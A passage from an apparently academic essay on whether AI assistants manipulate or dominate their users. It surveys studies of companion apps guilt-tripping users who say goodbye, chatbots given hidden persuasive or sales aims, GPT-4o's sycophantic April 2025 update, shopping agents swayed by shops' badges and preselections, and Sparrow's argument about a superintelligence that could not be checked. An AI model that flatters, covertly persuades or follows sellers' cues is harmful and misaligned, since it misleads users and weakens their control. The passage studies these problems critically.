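Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or romantic partner, provide the closest real parallel to the open guilt trip. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six widely used apps. They had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. In 37% of the 1,200 replies they examined, the companion used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making users feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. For example, one companion mentions a selfie it has taken and asks whether the user wants to see it.

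The figure describes replies to goodbyes, which many users never say. De Freitas and colleagues looked at three sets of conversations between people and chatbots and found goodbyes in about 12% to 23% of the conversations, more often in longer ones.

They then tried the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to see the chatbot as manipulative and to want to stop using it. This supports the guilt trip example because it suggests that pressure can work on people who notice and resent it.

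These experiments measured behaviour at the moment of leaving, not whether users could control the companion or the company behind it. Participants in a controlled chat could presumably leave easily, but long-standing users may find it much harder. De Freitas and colleagues mention that when the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported reactions resembling grief, and they could not have quickly replaced what they lost.

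Some of the pressure is much gentler. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions ended every turn with another question. One man said he had felt a bit down, talked about it and felt better, and his companion immediately asked him to tell it more. Another user's companion told him as he left for school that it wanted to hear all about his day that evening, as a good friend might. Under the condition Pepp and colleagues propose, whether this is manipulation depends partly on whether the app asks such questions because they keep people talking, which users' reports cannot establish.

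Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested hidden influence in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. They assigned each person to one of six versions of the conversation. In four, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and in two it had none. Some versions also used the person's profile. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

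Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other. This average includes people whose assistant had no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. People whose assistant had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief, which is a better indication of that effect. The researchers took the second rating straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

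Shen and colleagues also applied existing automated tests for manipulation and deception to the conversations. Most of the scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which correlated only weakly, at 0.14. This is less surprising if manipulation depends on the method used, as Klenk thinks, because a manipulative message can fail and an honest one can change someone's mind.

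The experiment itself resembles the case of the user who asked for covert steering, because participants agreed to take part knowing that the researchers were withholding some details. They could stop at any time, an ethics board had reviewed the deception, and the researchers explained the hidden aims afterwards. The influence was hidden while it worked, but other people oversaw the researchers who used it. A company could give its assistant the same instructions without any of these checks, and the belief ratings might be the same.

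The largest of these studies, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain, the first two of the four authors, work at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

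Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for her. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never go back to say so.

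The researchers rated "disempowerment potential" by how a conversation might affect someone's beliefs, values and actions. These ratings don't measure domination, although "disempowerment" sounds like it and "potential" sounds like unused power, because a user could come away with a distorted belief from an assistant she fully controlled. The ratings don't measure manipulation directly either. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree too readily with what users already thought, and users often sought that agreement.

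This resembles the case of the flattering subordinate. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. People can evidently reward an assistant for treating them in ways they might later regret. Their approval may influence how a company trains its next model, but it is a poor form of control because it does not reliably push the assistant in a direction they would accept on reflection.

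Sharma and colleagues also found a small number of users who called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that they submitted to its judgement. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself. It does not prove domination either, since someone who calls an assistant "Master" may be able to stop using it for good. Even a user who argues with the assistant every day may have no say in how the provider changes it.

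## Can an assistant dominate without manipulating?

A fourth household's assistant is scrupulously honest. Its user has coeliac disease, so gluten makes her ill, and over three years the assistant has built a record of what she can safely eat. It preselects nothing. When it suggests a loaf, it tells her that it is gluten-free and 40p cheaper than her usual one, and both claims are true whenever she checks. But she can't move the record to a rival assistant, she has forgotten most of what is in it, and the provider can change the assistant at any time without asking her.

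By any of the usual tests, nobody has manipulated her. The assistant hides nothing, doesn't mislead her and gives her reasons relevant to her choice. The provider designed it to show her those reasons, which should satisfy Klenk's test.

The provider still has a good deal of power over what she eats. It could announce that the assistant will no longer order from the only local shop with a decent gluten-free range, or that access to her record now costs £30 a month. She would know what was happening and would probably have to put up with it. Pettit would count either change as interference.

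Republicans regard an employer's power to sack someone at will as a standard case of domination, even though the employer is also taking back an offer. So the provider can't rule out domination by saying that it gave her an option she never had before and is entitled to take it back. She may also be worse off without the assistant than if she had never used it, because she stopped keeping track of her own diet.

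If unused power can dominate, the provider can dominate her without being able to manipulate her. Suppose outside auditors read every message and would block a misleading one before it reached her. The provider could still change the shops, the prices and the terms as it pleased, and she would be almost as dependent on it as before. This case is a reply to anyone who thinks that domination is always a kind of manipulation, and that the provider has power over her only because it could make the assistant lie to her.

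### Whose power it is

The software picks the loaf, the provider can rewrite the software, and the shop decides what to stock. Critics of such systems don't always distinguish between these powers. Hamilton, for example, attributes power to "algorithms, and the corporations that develop them". Muldoon and Raekstad are more specific in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, which discusses ride-hailing and food delivery. They argue that certain algorithms help sustain a system in which a company's owners and managers dominate its workers.

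The barrister Jamie Susskind also argues that the power comes from ownership. In Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023), he objects less to Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk than to "the idea of a Zuckerberg or Musk", someone who has unaccountable power simply because he owns a technology. If he is right, a kinder chief executive would do little to help the coeliac user.

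There is a good argument that the software itself cannot dominate anyone. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) discuss governments that automate decisions about matters such as traffic fines, bail and immigration. They say that automated systems have neither wills nor intentions, so on Pettit's account such systems cannot dominate.

They go further and argue that automation can make people freer. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has to decide what counts as suspicious. Voters may have approved the standard and courts may hear complaints, but the person being stopped is still partly subject to the officer's will. When a machine applies a fixed rule, the result doesn't depend on its mood or on how politely people treat it.

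The obvious objection is that the machine only carries out its builder's will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, rules set in advance are better than decisions made case by case. They quote the republican theorist Frank Lovett, who observes that people under public rules know where they stand and can plan around them without currying favour.

They concede that this is not enough. In their example, a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The algorithm only carries out the bankers' will if citizens lack equal influence over the bankers, customers can't contest the decisions, and not everybody could accept the reasons for them. Automation reduces domination only when these conditions are reversed.

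The grocery provider is much closer to this bank than to a well-run public agency. It also lacks the advantage Lovett describes, since it can rewrite its rule from one Friday to the next. The argument therefore shows that the software does not dominate, but it does not rule out that the provider does. Hamilton reaches a similar view, and treats *Rule by Automation* as compatible with his claim that algorithms threaten liberty.

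This defence of the software has limits. If Gädeke is right that there can be systemic domination without a dominator, a system might dominate people by giving them a lower status, even if it has no will. Sparks and Jayaram accept that republicans would then have no special reason to favour automation. In a footnote, they make an exception for highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", which they consider remote from their concerns. Such AI is less remote now that assistants carry out long tasks with little supervision, although whether any of them has a will is disputed.

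Sparks and Jayaram also suggest why people may dislike automated decisions even when nobody dominates them. It makes sense to criticise a machine's decision but not to resent the machine, whereas a human official may feel your resentment and act on it. If the coeliac user lost her shop, she could complain to the assistant and receive a polite apology without reaching anyone at the company who had to listen.

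### A friendly master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers an AI that is an agent and is far more intelligent than any human. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Most people who worry about such a superintelligence hope to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not make people free, because they would still be in the position of pets with a kind owner.

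Sparrow uses Pettit's 1997 definition, on which power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see those interests. He argues that a friendly AI would still dominate people, as a benevolent dictator does, even though it would interfere only for their good. Power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it when it stopped doing so.

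The AI might instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens' reasons, and they must be able to check it, ultimately by overthrowing it, if its reasons don't convince them. But people who write about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, it would consult people only because it chose to.

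Another proposal is to build the AI so that it never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he replies that people would remain at the machine's mercy as long as it could harm them if it ever wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine limited in this way would be an agent. Fixing its motives could also lock in a mistaken view of people's interests.

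The answer about built-in limits is the weakest part of the argument. Republicans care whether the machine can interfere, regardless of what it wants. But Sparrow accepts that people would stay free if the machine's design made it unable to want to harm them, so he has to show how this differs from a guarantee that it never will want to. He can say that republicans don't treat a master's settled good character as protection for the slave, but a character can change, and the guarantee is supposed to rule out such a change.

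Sparrow's AI does not need to deceive anyone or exploit a weakness. People might know everything about it and still have good reason to pander to it, as dogs do to their owners. His case is a large-scale version of the honest grocery assistant, except that the power belongs to the machine. He concludes that if there is a real risk of superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to pursue AI research at all.

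### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God would interfere only for good reasons and might well consult people first, but nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. God's inability to have immoral desires doesn't usually lead people to deny that God is an agent, so Sparrow's doubt that a machine with fixed motives could be an agent also looks weaker.

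Many people, including some nonbelievers, would like God to exist. If they accept Sparrow's reasoning, they have to give up that wish or reject one of his premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be completely free.

To support this, Luck describes two futures in which humanity grows decadent and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In the first, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can step in, and does. Luck thinks the second is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. On Luck's view, people should want "optimal" freedom, the most they can have while something can still interfere with them for the right reasons.

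Luck also compares the AI to a parent. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that removing parents' power altogether would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

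Anyone who gives this reply concedes that the AI would dominate people and disputes only how bad that would be. Luck's main example also involves preventing harm to others, which is a much better reason to interfere than protecting someone from her own choice of yoghurt. A republican can add that the power to prevent harm can itself be controlled. Police can stop a parent from hurting a child, and citizens can hold the police to account. The aliens are a harder case, because the people who would control the AI are the ones planning the attack.

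### A product that people can stop using

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) helps explain why Sparrow's argument can't be applied to a grocery assistant without changes. When an institution dominates people, republicans usually recommend reforming it, for example by limiting its mandate or replacing its officials. Legislators can change even an independent central bank's mandate, and occasionally do. If domination comes from a vast gap in capability between people and a machine, there is no institution to reform.

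The grocery provider is an ordinary company. Courts can fine it, legislators can regulate it, and customers can cancel, so Sparrow's claim that nobody could check the dominating power doesn't apply to it. His point about benevolence still applies, because a well-meaning provider that can change the terms at will has power over a dependent user. Much of his argument about consultation applies too, because a company that surveys its customers every month but is free to ignore the results isn't constrained by them.

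*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* also argues that a formal power to override a decision is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. This matters for ordinary products too. A user who does her own shopping when the assistant is down can cancel it without much trouble. For the coeliac user, cancelling would mean months of trial and error, and some of the errors would cause illness. The same product can therefore dominate one customer considerably and another hardly at all. Dependence can also grow gradually, so a customer may not notice when leaving is no longer realistic.

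### Advice that is hard to resist

A user can also come to depend on an assistant for knowledge about herself. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) proposes a personalised adviser that learns someone's values and helps her live by them. If she asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has cooked, the adviser compares who she is now with who she wants to become. It then reasons with her about what to do and leaves the decision to her.

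The philosopher Matthieu Queloz replied in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that the two sides of this conversation have unequal power. If they disagree about what she really values, the adviser can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier. Queloz argues that the adviser then speaks with "the added epistemic authority of superhuman recall and analytics", which she may find hard to resist, but he doesn't claim that this makes the adviser right.

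In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang accepts this description but sees nothing wrong with the result, because strong evidence *should* be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives told her the same thing, or she found the same pattern in years of her own journals, she ought to take it seriously, even though the evidence could be misleading.

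This is a convincing reply to a charge of manipulation. An adviser that gives someone accurate and relevant evidence treats her as someone who can reason. It could still mislead her by leaving out the ninety occasions when she felt as she does today, but an honest adviser would mention them. It would also recognise that anyone who has just changed her mind looks like an outlier at first. Lang discusses this difficulty at length, because an adviser has to decide whether to follow a user's new values or hold her to the old ones.

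The comparison with friends and journals is a weaker reply to a charge of domination. No company can alter thirty friends at once, and a paper journal stays in the user's possession. A provider that kept the record could delete parts of it, change how the adviser classified the 132 occasions, or start charging for access. The user relies on the record because she can't remember all those occasions herself, so she couldn't easily detect a change.

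Lang answers that a genuinely personalised adviser would take information only from its user, which should prevent outsiders from interfering. He admits that making companies comply and verifying that they do is a separate and tricky problem. Until someone solves it, the user depends on whoever keeps the record, even if everything the adviser has told her is true.

### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which changed the assistant that a very large number of people used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

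By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI did not intend the flattery. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined badly. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's stated approach. Theorists who think manipulation requires intention would probably find no manipulator here. Pepp and colleagues might count the model itself as one, if it learned to flatter because users responded well to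 flattery.

OpenAI's power to introduce the flattery is separate from the flattery itself. The company had that power on 23 April, before anyone had received the update, and still had it after the flattery was gone. It had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching the model the previous May. It used the same power to withdraw the update, a change most users presumably welcomed. If the update had made ChatGPT more candid instead, users would have had no reason to complain about flattery, but they would have had just as little say in the change.

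Users had some influence, since OpenAI was monitoring their feedback that weekend and quickly reversed the change. But nothing obliged it to do so, and it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

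Users influenced the assistant through their ratings but didn't control it, since their approval of individual answers probably helped produce an assistant many of them didn't want.

All software companies may have this power, but nobody seems to feel dominated when a word processor's menus move, because so little depends on them. OpenAI itself gave a reason to treat an adviser differently when it described "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

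### Sellers who steer the assistant

An honest assistant from a well-behaved provider can still be steered by the shops it visits, because a shop can now arrange its pages to influence customers' software, as it once did to influence the customers themselves. Koralus (2025) warns in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that people who rely on AI to make decisions may lose autonomy to "externally controlled choice architectures".

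Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They built an imitation online grocery store and sent 3,600 AI agents to shop there, using six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent had to choose between two products in six categories, such as pasta, milk and coffee. For some agents, the store preselected one product of each pair. For others, it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. In each group, the store nudged half of the agents towards one set of products and half towards the other, so that differences between the products would cancel out.

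Without a nudge, agents picked the target product about half the time. The table shows the estimated share of agents that picked it in each condition, first with the models' step-by-step reasoning off and then with it set to high.

| Condition | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Product labelled as highest in customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

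On average, more reasoning made the agents somewhat less likely to accept a preselected product but more likely to follow the satisfaction label, though the models differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 99% of the time, up from 91%. Halimeh and colleagues adapted their experiment from one with human participants, and they report that the agents responded more strongly to both nudges than those participants did.

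These figures probably overstate how easily a shop could defeat a user's wishes. The instructions mentioned a meal with friends and told each agent to select its "preferred product", but included nothing about price, diet or taste. An agent with so little information isn't obviously making a mistake when it takes the product with the happiest customers. If Levy is right that a default can work as a recommendation, accepting the preselected product may be reasonable too.

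Another experiment suggests that clearer instructions help. In one set of tests from September 2025, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied a product's odds of selection by about nine, but by only about 1.3 when the agent had instructions to ignore position and prioritise price. A "Sponsored" tag lowered the odds by about a fifth even without such instructions.

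Some messages that researchers call nudges also contain useful information. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes more than 80,000 experiments with lines of text that a shop might add below a product's title. For example, the agent might read that the product is a best seller, or that it cannot be returned. A careful human shopper would want to know the second.

Suppose, though, that a shop preselects its most expensive pasta because it knows that assistants tend to leave preselected options unchanged. The coeliac user's assistant accepts a gluten-free version at twice the usual price, and she has stopped checking the basket. The shop has decided what she will eat and what she will pay, but it is hard to say whom it has manipulated. None of the shop's messages reached her, and the assistant may not reason in the sense that theories of manipulation require.

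A fishmonger might once have got the same result by flattering a household's cook. He would have manipulated the cook, and the cook's employer would have lost some control over her dinner without ever hearing the flattery. When software does the cook's job, perhaps no person is manipulated, but the employer loses just as much control.

Whether the shop also dominates the user depends on how reliably it can do this and whether she can stop it. A shop that designs every page and can predict how assistants will respond has considerable power over customers who don't check their baskets. A single pasta brand has much less power because it has to compete for the badge and can't preselect itself.

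Someone who thinks the two wrongs are the same can reply that the shop has manipulated the user through her assistant. If she asks about the pasta and the assistant tells her in good faith that it is the best choice for her, the shop has caused her to believe something false, which could well be manipulation by Noggle's test. The reply is weaker if she never asks or looks, though she may still assume that the assistant chose the pasta to suit her. The coeliac user's original situation is a clearer case of domination without manipulation, because there she has no false beliefs for anyone to exploit.

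The provider could protect her by training the assistant to disregard badges and preselected products. She would be safer from the shop, but only as long as the provider chose to keep the protection.

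## Remedies that change the influence: opt-outs, disclosure, reasons and bans

Many remedies for nudging, like training an assistant to disregard badges, change the influence but not the power behind it. They let the user refuse the influence, disclose it to her, replace it with reasons, or ban it. All of them most directly address the complaint about manipulation. Their effect on domination depends largely on who can withdraw them.

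### Choice Engines and the easy exit

Sunstein has made the most ambitious case for AI that serves the user's own welfare and leaves her free to refuse. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) defines a Choice Engine as a tool, usually online, that uses some information about a person and her preferences to recommend what she should choose. For example, someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge, and receive a shortlist. A simple algorithm can do this, but Sunstein is mainly interested in engines that use AI and that the law authorises or requires.

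His argument starts from a fault in ordinary nudges, which usually treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than those with them, though the labels are largely meant to help the second group. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same fault, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. A nudge can therefore improve average behaviour and still leave people worse off overall.

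An engine could treat people differently. Sunstein suggests that an employer might enrol each employee in the pension plan most likely to improve her well-being, given everything relevant it knows about her. An engine with data on one employee's debt at 25% interest could advise her to pay that off first, which a uniform default cannot do.

The engine could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give the future too little weight. Sunstein imagines a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years. Many buyers would pass it over. He cites a study in which car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents off the purchase price. An engine could rank the cars as Good, Better and Best and explain the ranking, or label one car "Best For You" and show the others to anyone who asked.

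A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of a bad choice, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one forbids the choice or makes it very difficult. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom because they care about different things.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects this to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that choosers know things outsiders don't. He argues that Choice Engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome bias and a lack of information. But in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of his book on manipulation, he warns that self-interested actors might use such engines to exploit people's ignorance and biases, and that the engines might themselves be deceptive or manipulative.

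Much of what Sunstein describes is plainly not manipulation. The buyer asks which car to get, and the engine answers and shows her the fuel costs. But her ability to opt out has very little to do with why this isn't manipulation. Suppose the engine instead frightened her with a picture of a stranded family whenever she looked at the cheaper car. She could still buy that car with one click, but that wouldn't make the picture any more relevant to her decision. Similarly, the patient who hears only the survival figure can refuse the operation, but the surgeon's wording affects how she decides whether to refuse.

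Sunstein's moderate obstacles show that being able to opt out settles little about whether a nudge is manipulative. When people are choosing a pension plan, an "Are you sure?" prompt encourages them to reconsider, whereas requiring five more clicks just wears them down. Both leave every plan available, but a critic of manipulation should object much more to the clicks.

Serving the user's welfare does more to answer objections to a nudge than offering an opt-out does. If an engine really knows which plan suits her, most of the welfarist objection disappears, though not the Kantian one.

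Opting out does even less to reduce domination. A car buyer can reject any car the engine recommends, but she can't change how it ranks them. Sunstein suggests that an engine could count the harm a car does to other people, using a figure such as $100 per ton of carbon. Whoever sets that figure influences every ranking the engine produces. He also suggests letting people see the ranking with and without such costs, and letting them choose between a brief engine and a detailed one. These settings answer the republican objection better than the freedom to refuse individual purchases, because they give the user some say over the ranking rule. But the designer decides whether to offer them. And if the law required employers to use an engine, a worker who declined this year's plan would face the same engine next year.

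### Lost judgment

In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord objects that Choice Engines are most dangerous when they work. He cites Sunstein's remark that the words of Mill's *On Liberty* are about knowledge "but the music is romantic". If people should choose for themselves only because they know best, an AI that knows better weakens the case for leaving them alone. But Mill also thought that people develop judgment by choosing, much as they develop muscles by using them.

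A woman who accepts an engine's advice about one car loses almost nothing. McCord asks what happens if she accepts its advice on every significant decision for ten years. She can still opt out, but she may no longer be able to tell when she should. He adds that the better the engine performs, the more sensible it is to defer to it, so she gets less practice at deciding and falls further behind the engine.

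His evidence includes a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams they took without it. This supports the general worry about practice, but schoolwork differs from choosing a car or a pension. Students are supposed to acquire the skill, whereas many adults are content never to learn how to compare index funds. Sunstein could also reply that a person who lets an engine choose her funds has more attention for decisions she cares about.

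Losing the habit of weighing things up for oneself is a third complaint, separate from manipulation and domination. Suppose an engine always gives accurate and relevant reasons, and runs on software that the user owns and can alter. It does not manipulate her and nobody dominates her through it, yet after ten years she may still have lost that habit. Her loss need not involve a wrong. A driver who has forgotten how to read a map because of satellite navigation doesn't usually have a grievance against the company that made it, though she might if the company had set out to make her dependent.

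Lost judgment does make the other two complaints worse. McCord points out that people who have learned to defer to a good engine are poorly placed to notice when it starts exploiting them. They are also less able to leave, like the coeliac user who no longer remembers what she can safely eat.

The Cosmos Institute essay makes another argument that concerns domination. Choice Engines aim at what people would choose with enough information and no biases. Somebody has to decide whether wanting crisps at ten at night is a bias or a preference. McCord objects that the engine makes that decision while the user feels she is discovering what she really wants. He treats this loss of control and the loss of judgment as one loss of autonomy, but they need different remedies because she could regain either without the other. Practice might restore her judgment, and a say over the engine's standards would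 restore her control.

### Do nudges work when people know about them?

Disclosure would be an unattractive remedy if it made nudges useless. Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges typically "work best in the dark", a claim that was mainly conjecture for some years.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) was an early test of disclosure. It used advance directives, documents in which people say what medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. Several hundred Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers filled in a hypothetical directive online, covering five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. The form had answers already ticked, which favoured comfort for some participants and prolonging life for others. The researchers told half the participants about these defaults before they chose and the other half afterwards. Everyone then completed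 the directive again on a form with no defaults.

The table gives the average share of answers, across the five treatments, that favoured comfort.

| When people learned about the default | Comfort default | Prolong-life default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had not yet learned | 46.9% | 30.2% | about 17 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | about 10 points |
| After choosing, on the second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

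Advance warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without removing it, although the remaining effect was statistically significant for only one individual treatment, dialysis. The defaults had no detectable influence on people's overall goal for their care. More than three-quarters wanted comfort whichever form they got, presumably because they already had a firm view.

The researchers told participants in the notice that another group had the opposite default. This matters a great deal for the charge of manipulation, because nobody could sensibly take the ticked boxes as advice, so Levy's defence of defaults as recommendations does not apply here. The default was no longer secret, and participants knew it was no guide to what to choose, but it still influenced them.

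Most later studies also find that disclosure does not make a default ineffective. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, found no negative effect on average in an online experiment with 623 participants, a figure taken from their working paper. People who took longer to decide were more likely to keep the default if they knew about it. Among these slower deciders, those who most disliked pressure were more likely to abandon the default. This result is a little more encouraging than the one for advance directives, because it suggests that some people used the notice to think.

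The fullest review is *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, which combines 117 results from 23 publications and 15,855 participants. Nudges with a disclosure changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Two corrections for publication bias reduced this difference to roughly zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Bruns and colleagues found no significant difference between disclosed and covert nudges in the experiments that also had a group with no nudge.

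So disclosure probably weakens a default very little, but it can't be relied on to strengthen one. There is much less evidence about other nudges, since defaults account for 88% of the results. Only two results come from the field, and some of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, which may have inflated the effect. It is still nearly an open question how disclosure would change the effect of the surgeon's choice between a survival figure and a death figure.

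For defaults, at least, these findings support Schmidt's reply that a government can nudge openly without making its nudges useless.

### Telling people about a persuasive assistant

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that idea just before the rule took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy of the kind a party or campaign might support. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

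Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. Practically everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing from the label. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its aim.

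By the standard of Susser and colleagues, this fuller notice is a real cure, because the influence was no longer hidden. It is harder to say whether people also reasoned better. They reported arguing back more, which suggests that they did. But some of the chatbot's evidence may have been good, and a person who discounts a sound argument because of who is making it has not obviously reasoned better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved, but their experiment doesn't show how much change was justified.

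Notices did much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did.

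Another group used the same kind of chatbot but was warned that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. In that group 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from 61.2% was not statistically significant. Many people seem not to have connected the label with the chatbot's advice. Participants who had seen the labels averaged only 35% when Salvi and colleagues scored how accurately they could name the books the system had favoured.

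The results of the two experiments are compatible. People learned from the political notice exactly what the chatbot would argue and how, but learned from the shopping notice only that it would promote something. Most people also have less reason to resist a push towards one novel over another than to resist political persuasion.

Flattery may be even harder to counter. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Those who saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less and thought it less objective. But the banner did not reliably change how right they felt they had been, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning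 changes what people think of the AI, whereas flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which the warning did not affect.

This case resembles the open guilt trip, but is more pleasant. By Noggle's test, the chatbot still manipulates a user if she ends up with a mistaken view of her quarrel, and the banner seems to do little to prevent that.

### What a notice cannot tell the user

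Suppose the grocery assistant writes beside the wholemeal loaf, "I chose this because it is healthier than your usual one." This notice addresses the first complaint well because it reaches the user while she is deciding, concerns the choice in front of her, and gives her a reason she can reject.

Notifying users of each nudge is nearly useless against domination. To have control over the provider's power, users need to know what the rule for "healthier" is, who wrote it, when it last changed, whether other households get the same one, and who has to answer an objection. A user who reads fifty notices a week still learns none of this. In Bovens's terms, she has token transparency but not type transparency. A published rule with a record of every change would serve her better, even if she never read it, because a consumer group could read it.

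Personalisation makes nudges harder to challenge collectively. Koralus points out that if one person sees a warning about sugar and her neighbour does not, they have no shared experience from which to start a public argument. In the extreme case, people share only a general notice that their AI may contain nudges in the public interest, which he thinks would give the public about as much control as a cookie banner does.

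The provider also writes the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr observe that a statement of purpose depends on what the chatbot's operator reports, and can mislead. They want such statements to be binding and open to audit. That would help with domination, but the help would come from the auditors and the binding rule rather than from the notice itself.

### Assistants that ask questions

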